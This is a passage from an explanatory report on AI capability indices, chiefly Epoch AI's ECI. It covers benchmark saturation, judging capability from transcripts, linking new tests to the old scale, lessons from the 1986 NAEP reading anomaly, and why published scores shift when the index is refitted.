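Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.449. This noise amounts to about 11 percentage points at a score of 50%, 2 at 95% and 0.4 at 99%. It shrinks exactly as fast as the curve flattens, so a score of 99% measures a model's capability as precisely as a score of 50%. Precision therefore depends only on the slopes and the number of scores.

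Zhu acknowledges this and explains that he had little choice given the data. A beta distribution, which Epoch uses, had no best-fitting solution in his method. Separate noise levels for each benchmark also failed, because the estimated noise could fall to zero on benchmarks with very few scores. Epoch's Bayesian fit probably avoids these problems because its priors make extremely low noise implausible.

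A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. If the leading models scored around 95% on every test and the weakest around 50%, Epoch's noise formula would multiply the leading models' standard error by 2.3, from 0.084 to 0.19, which would erase their advantage. The real effect must be smaller, since leading models also take hard tests on which they score in the middle of the range. Taking more tests can therefore make up for saturation, as long as some of the additional tests are unsaturated.

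The standard errors also don't account for faults in the ten linking benchmarks. Zhu could test nine of them for signs that they worked differently for models from different years. Six showed such signs, possibly because models had seen the questions in training. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998). But when he used the capability estimates without correcting for their error, removing the six slowed the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices from 0.89 to 0.38 a year in logarithms.

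Because his model could not detect saturation, Zhu measured it separately. Each month he took the top tenth of models released so far and counted a benchmark as saturated once at least half of them scored within a chosen distance of 100%. The result depends heavily on that distance:

| Distance from 100% | Saturated benchmarks, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 1 |
| 5 percentage points | 3 |
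| 10 percentage points | 6 |

At the 5-point threshold, the three saturated benchmarks are HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning (2023), the hardest level of the MATH problems (2025), and the OTIS problems (2026). Zhu's counts are far lower than those of Akhtar and colleagues, who found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues checked whether the leading models' scores were distinguishable, while Zhu checked whether they were close to 100%. Zhu's method therefore misses benchmarks where broken questions keep every model from scoring above, say, 85%. GSM8K never counts as saturated at the 5-point threshold, although it barely separates models that score above 90%.

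### Getting more information from solved questions

Models that all answer a question correctly may still differ in how they reached the answer, and a percentage score doesn't show that difference. The usual response to saturation is to write harder questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, instead tests whether transcripts can supply some of the missing information. Transcripts are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

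To simulate saturation with past models, the researchers divided them into half-year groups and used each group to predict the capability of the next. Questions that the earlier group's three most capable models had all answered correctly formed an easy set, and the rest formed a hard set. The prediction methods could use only correct transcripts from the easy set, for up to 100 questions per subject. The researchers then measured the new models' capability on the hard set with item response theory and compared it with the predictions.

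In the most successful method, a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same question and judges which came from the more capable model. It reads each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of any preference for the first or second position.

Turning these verdicts into a capability estimate takes much the same steps as reading a capability from a benchmark score. The researchers convert the number of wins between two models into log odds. From pairs of older models, whose capabilities they know, they estimate k, the amount by which the log odds rise for each unit of difference in capability. Each comparison between a new model and an older one then gives an estimate:

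estimated capability = capability of the older model + log odds of winning / k

Suppose a new model wins 75 of 100 comparisons with an older one. After a small correction that keeps the odds finite, the log odds are about 1.07. If k is 1, the new model is 1.07 units more capable than the older one. The final estimate is a weighted average over all the older models and benchmarks.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, which means a typical error of about 0.5 units. A baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the previous group had a mean squared error of 1.37, which means a typical error of about 1.2 units. Three other methods had mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01. One counted features such as length and expressions of doubt, one converted transcripts into numerical representations of their text, and one had a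 judge rate each transcript from 1 to 10. None of the three was significantly better than the baseline in the main test, which also accounted for how uncertain the predictions were.

The baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the previous half-year's average. A forecast that continued the trend would have been a harder baseline to beat. The comparison shows that correct answers contain information that a saturated score lacks, but it exaggerates how much the judge adds to what an observer would already expect.

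The results also vary by subject. Averaged over the two periods, the judge had a smaller error than the baseline in all four subjects, but the difference was statistically significant only in coding (an error of 0.14, compared with 2.14 for the baseline) and cybersecurity (0.26 compared with 1.39). In those two subjects, models work through many steps and use tools, which may leave more traces of skill. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could go back to early 2024, the judge did no better than the baseline in four of ten cases.

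The worst failure came in early 2025 with the study's first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Judges from late 2024 underestimated these models' mathematical capability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved their error, but the difference was not statistically significant with only five such models. The method had been calibrated on one kind of model and was unreliable when a new kind appeared, which is when people most need a reliable measurement.

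A judgement about which model is more capable can be correct but superficial, as an example from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* shows. Two models correctly answered a question about quantum mechanics, one in a few lines and the other with a detailed derivation. The judge preferred the detailed answer whichever one it saw first, and was right about which model was more capable, but it missed a mistake in the derivation. Reading more transcripts won't remove this kind of error. In mathematics in early 2026, the judge's predictions became worse as it saw more questions.

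Another difficulty is that companies usually hide the reasoning of their leading models. Removing this reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. But even with all reasoning hidden, the judge beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The method also needs older models whose capability is already known from harder questions, and it works worst when the strongest of these are missing. It could help an index cover a gap of some months while developers prepare a new test. If used for longer, it would have to calibrate new judgements on models that had been measured only by judgement, and errors like those of early 2025 could accumulate.

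## How a new, harder test is linked to the old scale

A score on a new benchmark is of little use in an index until the index's maintainers know the benchmark's difficulty and slope. They estimate both using models that have been scored on the new benchmark and already have a capability estimate from older ones. Educational testers call this step linking.

The simplest method converts the shared models' scores on the new test into logits. It then stretches and shifts the logits until they have the same mean and the same spread as the models' capabilities on the old scale:

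C = M_old + (S_old / S_new) × (logit(p) − M_new)

M_old and S_old are the mean and standard deviation of the shared models' capabilities. M_new and S_new are the mean and standard deviation of the same models' logits on the new test.

Suppose three shared models have capabilities of 140, 145 and 150 and score 12%, 27% and 50% on the new test. Their logits are −1.99, −0.99 and 0. The capabilities have a mean of 145 and a standard deviation of 5, and the logits have a mean of about −1 and a standard deviation of about 1. One logit therefore corresponds to 5 ECI points, or a slope of 0.2 logits per point. A newer model that has taken only the new test scores 73%, a logit of 0.99. This is about 1.99 above the mean logit, so the model's capability is 145 + 5 × 1.99, or about 155.

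Linking works only if the order of models on the new test, and the gaps between them, reflect the same ability that the old tests measure. A conversion formula could still be fitted to a test of a different skill, but the converted scores would no longer measure the original ability.

### How errors build up

A link can get both the zero and the unit wrong. Errors in the zero add up, so if each link places its test one point too high, four links place the last test four points too high. Errors in the unit multiply. If every link inflates gains by 5%, four links inflate them by 22% (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22), and a real gain of 20 points looks like 24. If the unit errors are independent and typically 5%, some of them cancel, and the typical error after four links is about 10% (5% × √4).

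Noise in the shared models' old capability estimates tends to make the new scale too wide, because the measured spread of these models includes noise as well as real differences. If the noise is a third as large as the real spread, it raises the standard deviation by about 5% (√(1 + 1/9) ≈ 1.05), and the new scale comes out 5% too wide. This noise is worst when the shared models are near the ceiling of the old tests, which is usually when people want a new test. Noise in the new scores has the opposite effect, because it increases S_new and compresses the scale. The two effects may roughly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

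Epoch reports that the pace of progress has nearly doubled since April 2024. A 22% error would be too small to explain that change, but it could make a steady pace appear to speed up or slow down modestly.

### Linking everything at once

Epoch fits all the benchmarks in the ECI together instead of linking them one after another, so a new benchmark connects to the scale through every model that has taken it and at least one other.

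The joint fit has a clear advantage over a chain, where a fault in one link affects every test above it. In a joint fit, a new mathematics test may connect to the old scale through dozens of models and many other benchmarks. Independent errors along these routes partly average out, but errors common to all of them remain. The oldest and newest models have few tests in common, so most routes between them pass through the same middle generation of models. If something distorts that generation's scores, adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not correct the distortion.

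A joint fit can link two groups of benchmarks only if some models have taken tests from both. If none have, adding 50 points to every capability and difficulty in the second group would not change any predicted score. The software would still return a number for every model, but the gap between the groups would come from the penalty or the prior, not from any test result. An index with very little overlap has nearly the same problem, and its published scores look no different from well-supported ones.

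Because the fit is joint, scores on a new test can also change the estimates for models that never took it. This is one reason published scores get revised.

### The floor problem

Developers usually make new tests hard for current models, so the first scores are close to zero and give little information about where a test belongs on the scale.

Suppose two models are 5 ECI points apart, and on a test with 100 questions the weaker one answers 2 correctly and the better one answers 4. Their logits are −3.89 and −3.18, a difference of 0.71 over 5 points, so the slope is 0.143 per point. To get from 4% to 50%, a model would have to gain 3.18 / 0.143 points, which puts the test's difficulty 22 points above the better model. If the weaker model had answered one more question correctly, the estimate would be 53 points above the better model.

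| Correct answers, weaker model | Correct answers, better model | Slope | Difficulty above the better model | Predicted score of a model 20 points above the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.28 | 11 points | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.14 | 22 points | 42% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.06 | 53 points | 12% |

Luck alone can move a result from one row to another. A model with a 2% chance of solving each question gets exactly one right in 27% of attempts, two in 27% and three in 18%. At their recent pace, the best models gain 20 points in about a year and a half. These results therefore don't show whether the test will be nearly solved by then or still almost entirely unsolved.

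One more correct answer from the weaker model raises the estimated difficulty by 31 points, while one fewer lowers it by 11, so on average chance errors also make the test look harder than it is. Very easy questions can inflate the estimate too. Adding one that both models solved would bring their scores to about 3% and 5% and raise the estimated difficulty from 22 to 28 points above the better model. Running the models again would not remove this error.

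Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The difficulty estimates for these benchmarks were also much less certain than those for older ones.

Epoch's newer Bayesian fit should reduce the problem, because it would pull an unusually shallow slope like 0.06 towards the slopes of other benchmarks. But those slopes differ a lot. A score of 4% puts the benchmark's difficulty 15 points above the model's capability if the slope matches ARC-AGI's (0.21), and 40 points above if it matches WeirdML's (0.08). The first scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, most of them zero, could not have shown which estimate was right either.

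The uncertainty shrinks once better models score near the middle of the new test's range, provided they have also taken other tests on which their scores are well away from both 0% and 100%. Without those other scores, the index would set the capability of a model that scored 50% on the new test equal to whatever difficulty the early results had suggested for that test.

### Too little overlap, or the wrong kind

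The most useful models for linking two tests are those that score in the middle range on both, and there may be few of them. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, scores rise from 10% to 90% over about 22 ECI points. If a new test is equally steep and 15 points harder, the two ranges overlap by only 7 points, or about half a year of progress. If it is more than 22 points harder, no model scores between 10% and 90% on both. A test with a shallow slope, such as WeirdML, has a range of about 55 points, so it is useful for connecting models from different years.

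More shared models make the link more precise. Suppose a model's ability on any one test typically differs by 5 points from its general capability. Four shared models would then place the new test to within about 2.5 points, and 25 would place it to within about 1 point. This assumes that the differences are independent, which they often aren't among models from one developer. In Ho and colleagues' data, for example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. If mostly Claude models had taken a new programming test, the fit would make the test look too easy, and so would underrate other companies' models that took it.

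School testing programmes also have incomplete tables of scores, but they plan which scores will be missing. Each student gets one of several booklets containing some of the questions, and a design sets which questions go into each booklet. *Booklet Designs in Large-scale Assessments* (2009) warns that a poorly chosen design can substantially bias the estimates of both question difficulty and student ability.

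No one plans which AI models are tested on which benchmarks. Developers prefer to run new models on new tests, and they decide which results to publish. If they published scores on a new test only for models that did well, the test would look easier than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. To limit this bias, it runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, since both report results whatever the outcome.

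Most models' estimated capabilities stayed similar when Ho and colleagues required fewer tests per model, which is reassuring about the estimates for individual models. It is weaker evidence that older and newer tests are reliably linked, because the check did not specifically reduce the number of models connecting them.

The link between tests is less certain in the early part of the scale, where few models were scored on more than one test. Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, so they restricted their main analysis to data from 2023 or later. When they added about 100 earlier scores, the estimated pace of progress at the frontier fell from 0.55 to 0.42 raw units a year. Progress may have been slower before 2023, but with so few shared models it is hard to distinguish slow progress from a poor link, and they consider the early results much less reliable.

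### Old tests that models have trained on

Training on an old test's questions can distort the new test's place on the scale, even if no model has seen the new questions. Suppose all the models that took both tests had seen the old questions, and this makes their capabilities look 3 points too high. Their scores on the new test aren't inflated, so the new test looks 3 points harder than it is. Later models that take only the new test are then also rated 3 points too high. Retiring the old test wouldn't fix this, because the error is now in the new test's estimated difficulty.

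Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers optimise their models for particular benchmarks or report scores selectively. They compared reported benchmarks, on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a score, with unreported ones, on which none had. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. From these they chose the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with the most models.

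Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' capabilities separately from each group of benchmarks. They included the same anchor benchmark in both groups to put the estimates on one scale, and repeated the comparison with different anchors. On average, estimated capabilities were 0.12 raw units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. They describe this difference as a sixth of a year's progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is closer to a fifth.

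A difference of this size could easily arise by chance. For each anchor, Ho and colleagues randomly split the other benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times and measured the difference in capability between the groups. The probability that a random split would produce a difference at least as large as the real one (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor. The comparison therefore provides no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting.

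The comparison is also a weak test of whether either occurs. It covers only nineteen benchmarks, and a developer can optimise for a benchmark without publishing a score on it. More fundamentally, if every model gained the same advantage on the reported benchmarks, the fit would give those benchmarks a lower difficulty and leave the capabilities unchanged, so the comparison can reveal only advantages that some models have and others lack. A shared advantage would not distort comparisons between those models, but it would distort comparisons with older models that lacked it. The comparison also excludes benchmarks from before 2024, which developers have had the longest time to optimise for and which connect the early models to the rest of the scale.

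### When the score depends on the harness

Many new tests are agentic, meaning that a model works through a task in many steps, often with tools. The model's score then depends partly on the harness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a custom adapter.

The two results would place ARC-AGI-3 at very different points on the scale. Astra has an ECI of 166. If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 0.2, Astra's score of 62.7% would put the test's difficulty at about 163, and its score of 99.9% would put it at about 131. The estimate of 131 is especially unreliable because 99.9% is so close to the ceiling, but even a much smaller difference between harnesses would change where the test is placed.

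For linking, the test-taker is the model together with its harness. If a model takes the old tests with a simple harness and the new test with an elaborate one, the new test looks too easy, and other models that take it with a simple harness look weaker than they are. Ho and colleagues note that the external results in their data generally come from different setups for different models, even on the same benchmark. They excluded results from the many specialised harnesses for SWE-bench Verified, partly because these systems are rarely run on several benchmarks and partly because heavy optimisation for one test would misrepresent general capability.

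### The reading test that went wrong in 1986

The best-known failure of linking in educational testing involved the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American students. Its managers wanted to modernise the test while keeping results comparable over time. In 1984 they introduced item response theory, which in principle let them link new results to old ones.

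The next reading results, from 1986, appeared to show a substantial fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, called the drops "unbelievable" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*). Results in the other subjects looked normal, and neither the publishers of other tests nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading. NAEP delayed its report on reading trends while it looked for an explanation.

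Beaton and colleagues even considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, had affected the scores. They ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control beyond reasonable doubt. They could not rule out that changes in how NAEP gave the test had lowered the scores. They could not estimate the size of that effect from the existing data, because every student in 1986 had taken the changed test, and the effect of the changes was mixed with any real difference between the students of 1984 and 1986.

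A panel of outside experts was firmer and blamed changes in the test's design and administration, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions. The panel suspected that these changes hurt weaker readers most, because the gap between low and high scores had widened. It also suggested that the 1984 results had been unusually high. But one member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued that the drop in scores was real, partly because schools had moved away from phonics. Edward Haertel, the panel's chairman, replied that curricula do not change quickly enough to explain such a large drop.

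In 1988, NAEP ran a bridge study to separate the effect of changes in the students from the effect of changes in the test. It gave the 1984 version to one sample of students and the 1986 version to another. If the samples are random, any difference between their results beyond chance must come from the versions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average fell from 290 in 1984 to 280 in 1986. If students in 1988 then averaged 290 on the 1984 version and 281 on the 1986 version, the change of version would account for 9 of the 10 points.

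*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading performance had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to Rothman (1990) in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. Most of the apparent fall probably arose because NAEP had asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It still described the results as not fully understood, and NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trend.

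The failure showed that repeating old questions links two tests only if those questions stay equally difficult. A question can become harder when it comes after different material or when students have less time for it, which makes the students appear weaker than they are. According to NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008), the programme responded by keeping questions in fixed blocks, replacing only a few blocks at a time, and no longer assuming that a question's difficulty in one arrangement applies to another. Where possible, it links two versions by giving them to equivalent random samples of students instead of relying on shared questions.

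NAEP also split into two programmes, a main one that could adopt new methods and a long-term one that kept the old procedures. When the long-term programme changed its procedures in 2004, it ran the old and new versions side by side. The results differed by only a few points, as Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*. Continuing to run an old test costs money, though, and by December 2016 NAEP had postponed the next long-term round twice, mainly for budget reasons.

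### What carries over to AI tests

A bridge study is easier to run with AI models than with students. Students learn and get tired, so NAEP had to compare different groups. A model with fixed weights can take both versions of a test, or the same test with two harnesses, without the first attempt affecting the second. Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 amount to a bridge study with one model. To convert scores from one harness to the other, testers would need results from many models, because the adapter might help other models much less than it helped Astra.

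Most of the causes suspected in 1986 do not apply to models. The time of year makes no difference to a model, and neither does the order of questions if it answers each one in a fresh session. The comparable conditions for a model are the prompt, the tools, the memory and the amount of text it may process. Epoch changed one of these when it increased the text allowance for FrontierMath tenfold. Testers can measure the effect of such a change by running several models under both the old and new settings. They can do this even years later if the models are still available, whereas NAEP could not retest the students of 1986.

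Such an error would also be harder to notice in an AI index. NAEP's staff became suspicious because reading ability across a whole country rarely changes much in two years. AI capability changes quickly, so if a faulty link exaggerated the newest models' scores, the increase could easily pass for progress. But NAEP was trying to detect small changes, while the best ECI score rises by about 14 points a year. A linking error of a point or two would hardly affect the trend over several years, although it could reverse the order of two leading models.

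Linking generations of AI models requires running the same models on both tests. NAEP's preferred remedy, equivalent random samples, won't work here because the models of 2026 are not another sample from the population of 2024. Developers withdraw older commercial models, but anyone can keep a model with openly published weights and run it on each new benchmark. A standard group of such models would provide overlap that does not depend on what developers choose to report. The group would need new members regularly, since its oldest ones would eventually score close to zero on every new test.

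## Why published scores change when the set of tests changes

A model's ECI score can change months after its release, even if its weights stay the same. Whenever Epoch AI adds results, it re-estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope, so scores from June and September come from different fits. Epoch says that values may shift slightly "even for models whose data have not changed".

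Suppose models X and Y have both taken test A, which has a slope of 0.2. X scored 50% and has an estimated capability of 140, while Y scored 73% and has an estimated capability of 145. Y then does better than expected on a new test, and its estimate rises to 147. A model at 147 should score 80% on test A, but Y scored 73%. The fit can remove this mismatch by raising the difficulty of test A from 140 to 142. Because X scored 50% on test A, its estimate then rises to 142 as well, although nobody has tested X again.

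The effect in the real index is usually much smaller, because each test's estimated difficulty depends on the scores of many models. If ten models had equally informative scores on test A and one model's index score rose by 2 points, the test's difficulty would rise by only about 0.2. But a new benchmark often adds results for many recent models at once. If those results raised the index scores of five of the ten models by 2 points, test A's difficulty would rise by about 1 point, and so would the index score of any model that had taken only test A.

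New benchmarks arrived quickly in 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 8 July that Epoch AI had started tracking nine more in June, on subjects such as cybersecurity, forecasting and research-level physics, and another 13 since then. Epoch also added seven of the latest ones to the ECI.

### Scores in dated copies

Old copies of Epoch's data show how much scores have changed. An early edition, whose newest models date from September 2025, used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The table compares that edition with the data from 1 September 2026. When the early edition rated a model at several levels of reasoning effort, the table uses the highest rating.

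| Model | Settings in the early edition | Early edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | one | 96.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | one | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | one | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | one | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | one | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Grok 4 | one | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |
| o3 | several | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
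| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | several | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

These changes have at least three causes: new results for the model itself, the refit, and changes in Epoch's method. The published tables don't separate these causes, but some comparisons help distinguish them.

Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, give a rough idea of the refit's effect, because probably no one ran many new tests on them after 2025. The four models' scores fell by 0.05 to 2 points. Kimi K2's score rose by 5.7 points, while other models with similar early scores rose by only about 1 point. Most of its gain must therefore come from something specific to Kimi K2, most likely new test results.

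The main change in method was that Epoch stopped rating each setting separately and began using a model's best result on each test across all settings, according to a March 2026 report in AIgazine. This can give a model a better set of scores than any one setting achieved. In the early edition, for example, o4-mini scored 17% on FrontierMath and 82% on the OTIS problems at high effort, but 19% on FrontierMath at medium effort. A combined entry uses the 19% for FrontierMath and the 82% for OTIS.

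We can estimate the method's effect by comparing the 37 models, excluding the two anchors, that appear in both copies and had between 130 and 150 points in the early one. The 13 models with several settings gained a median of 2.1 points, and the 24 with one setting gained a median of 1.0. The difference of about 1 point is a plausible estimate of the effect, but it may partly reflect new tests, because most of the models with several settings were leading reasoning models, which also tend to get more new tests.

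It is harder to explain why scores rose for models with only one setting. Combining settings should have made GPT-5 look more capable, and because its score is fixed at 150, the other models' scores should have fallen. Something else must have outweighed this effect, most likely new results, new benchmarks or both, but the two tables don't show which mattered more.

OpenAI's o1 is also an example of why it helps to give the date of a score. In the early edition, it scored 140.7 at high and 140.8 at medium effort. It scored 142.3 in Epoch's analysis of the speed-up since April 2024 and 142.7 in the September data. The last revision is negligible, but the total change is about 2 points, or seven weeks of progress at the recent pace of the best models.

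Comparing scores from different editions can therefore distort the gap between two models. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 is 15.4 points ahead of o3. If o3's score is taken from the early edition instead, the lead becomes 18.2 points.

Epoch's uncertainty intervals don't fully cover such revisions. For 10 of the 37 models, the early score lies outside the 90% interval in the September data. Seven of those ten models, including o3 (interval 145.3 to 148.5), had several settings. An interval describes the uncertainty under one method, so it doesn't account for a later decision to combine settings.

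The later switch to a Bayesian fit could also change scores without any new test results, partly because it came with a stricter rule for which models to include. When a model is excluded, its results no longer help estimate the difficulties of the benchmarks it took, which can slightly change the scores of the remaining models.

### A one-point lead in June 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index in June 2026. ProPakistani reported that Epoch gave it 161 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 160. Miller (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Sets New AI Benchmark Over OpenAI*, reported 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Fable 5 had 162.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7.

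Both scores rose by more than the one-point lead that ProPakistani reported, but their order stayed the same. A reader who compared Fable 5's June score with GPT-5.5 Pro's September score would have wrongly ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first.

Claims about past rankings also depend on which edition of the index is used. In its July newsletter, Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus ended that lead in February 2024, scoring 126.5 to GPT-4's 126.2. If a refit lowered Claude 3 Opus by half a point relative to GPT-4, GPT-4's lead would last until April 2024, about 13 months instead of 11 and a half. A change of that size is realistic, since the gap between the two models was 1.1 points in the early edition and 0.3 in September. GPT-4 would hold the record in either case, because the second-longest lead, o1's,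 lasted little more than three months.

### How the anchors move distant scores

Epoch converts raw capabilities to ECI points using the distance between two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If a refit changes that distance, every other score changes, and scores far from the anchors change most.

The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's estimated capability, widening the estimated gap between the two models by 5%. A model that scored 170 was 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is now 40 / 1.05 = 38.1 points above, so its score falls to 168.1, although its raw capability is unchanged. If the gap widens because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability falls, the model goes from 20 points above GPT-5 to 20 / 1.05 = 19.0 points above, so its score falls only to 169.0.

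| Score before | Change if GPT-5 looks better | Change if Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| 140 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 170 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| 200 | −3.3 | −2.4 |

In both cases the anchors stay at exactly 130 and 150, and Epoch AI gives them no uncertainty. Newer models have wider intervals the further they score above GPT-5. In the September data, the interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (which scores 149.6), 3.8 for Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 (162.5). Uncertainty about the anchors would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of hard tests for the newest models.

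Fable 5's interval suggests how uncertain the distance between the anchors could be. It extends about 3.2 points to either side, which is 10% of the model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that uncertainty must come from Fable 5's own results, so the distance between the anchors is probably uncertain by less than 10%. A 5% revision to that distance would be large but not implausible.

A change in the anchors might also explain why Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro rose together between June and September. Their distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew by about 5% and 6%, as they would if the estimated distance between the anchors had shrunk by about 5%. But new benchmarks that suited both models would have had the same effect, and two rounded scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

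If only the anchors had changed, plotting the new scores of all the other models against their old ones would give a straight line. The scores from the early edition and September don't fit one. LLaMA-7B, at 96 points, did not move, LLaMA-65B, at 112, fell by 2, and GPT-4, at 126, rose by half a point. Changing the scale's zero point and unit cannot produce this pattern, so the refit must also have changed the models' positions relative to one another.

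### What happens when benchmarks are missing

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. They removed some of the benchmarks at random (they do not specify what fraction), refitted the index and measured how fast the best models improved. They did this 100 times. The median pace was 0.54 raw units a year, very close to the 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. That is about 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 10 to 15.

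The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks, but the choice of benchmarks still adds considerable uncertainty. The range from the random selections is about as wide as the 95% confidence interval for the trend in the full data (0.45 to 0.67), which reflects only how closely the leading models follow a straight line.

Removing benchmarks at random is also a milder change than a real index goes through. As models improve, the old tests stop being informative at around the same time, and newer kinds of tests replace them. A random selection nearly always keeps some tests from every period. If Ho and colleagues had dropped 19 of their 38 benchmarks each time, any given group of ten old benchmarks would have disappeared completely in only about one selection in 5,000, and so probably in none of 100 attempts.

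A stricter check would be to fit the index twice, once with only the older benchmarks and once with only the newer ones, and compare the gaps between models that have informative scores in both groups. If the newer benchmarks showed much larger or smaller gaps, replacing the old ones would change the measured pace of progress. This comparison is difficult because few models score in the middle range on both old and new benchmarks.

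The pace is also an average over many models, so individual scores can change a lot without affecting it much. If half the leading models rose by 3 points and the other half fell by 3, the trend might hardly change, but the ranking could be very different.

Choosing a different anchor benchmark had a small effect, but that check used the same scores throughout. Revisions of the index usually follow from new scores, so the check is little evidence of how much future revisions will change it.

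### Hidden weights

A subject's influence on the scores depends on how many benchmarks cover it and how informative they are, because the fit has no list of subject weights. Adding tests therefore changes how much different subjects count, even if nobody intends it.

Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count roughly twice, which can separate tied models even if neither answers a new question. Suppose a model's score on a programming benchmark implies a capability of 150, its score on a mathematics benchmark implies 140, and the two are equally informative. The combined estimate is 145. If someone splits the programming benchmark in two and the model does equally well on both halves, the estimate becomes (150 + 150 + 140) / 3, or 146.7. A model with the opposite strengths would fall from 145 to 143.3, leaving the two models about 3.3 points apart.

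Adding two programming benchmarks with similar tasks affects an index much as adding two halves of one benchmark would. When the ECI grew from 41 benchmarks in mid-June 2026 to 59 in September, the 18 new ones made up 31% of the total, but their share of the influence on scores could be larger or smaller. New tests tend to be unsaturated, which makes them more informative about leading models, but at first they cover fewer models. They affect the scores of old models that never took them only indirectly, when the index is refitted.

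Such a shift in weights can be desirable. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and a set from 2023 would poorly reflect what people use AI for in 2026. But when a model gains a point, readers can't tell whether new evidence has shown that it is generally better or whether the index now contains more tests of what it was already good at.

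Fitting the results for individual questions would solve the splitting problem, but a subject with many more questions than others would still have extra influence. Ho and colleagues also suggest that users give more weight to the benchmarks they consider reliable or relevant. Doing so makes the weights visible but requires a judgement about what matters.

### Plans for rebasing the index

When Epoch introduced the index, one reader asked how Epoch planned to rebase it over time. The reader thought it was a mistake to leave out models from before 2023, because a longer series that included saturated tests would show whether the method would still work when the current tests became too easy.

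Epoch AI replied that its rough plan was to keep the values of both anchors fixed as it added benchmarks. It also planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks and see the scores under different "rebasings". It had left out the earlier models because data on them were sparse, and it was collecting more. Epoch later extended the data back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

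Fixing the index's two anchors keeps scores in a familiar range, but the unit can still change because the distance between the anchors depends on which tests are in the index. Letting users choose the benchmarks would show directly how much a score depends on them. Epoch now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, each based on part of the full set of benchmarks, and one for cybersecurity that includes additional tests.

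Epoch could keep old scores stable by fixing the difficulties and slopes of established benchmarks and estimating only those of new ones, as Zhu did with his ten linking benchmarks. Adding a test would then no longer change the score of a model that had not taken it. But any error in the fixed values would remain and carry over to the estimates for each new test, whereas refitting can correct old estimates as new results arrive.

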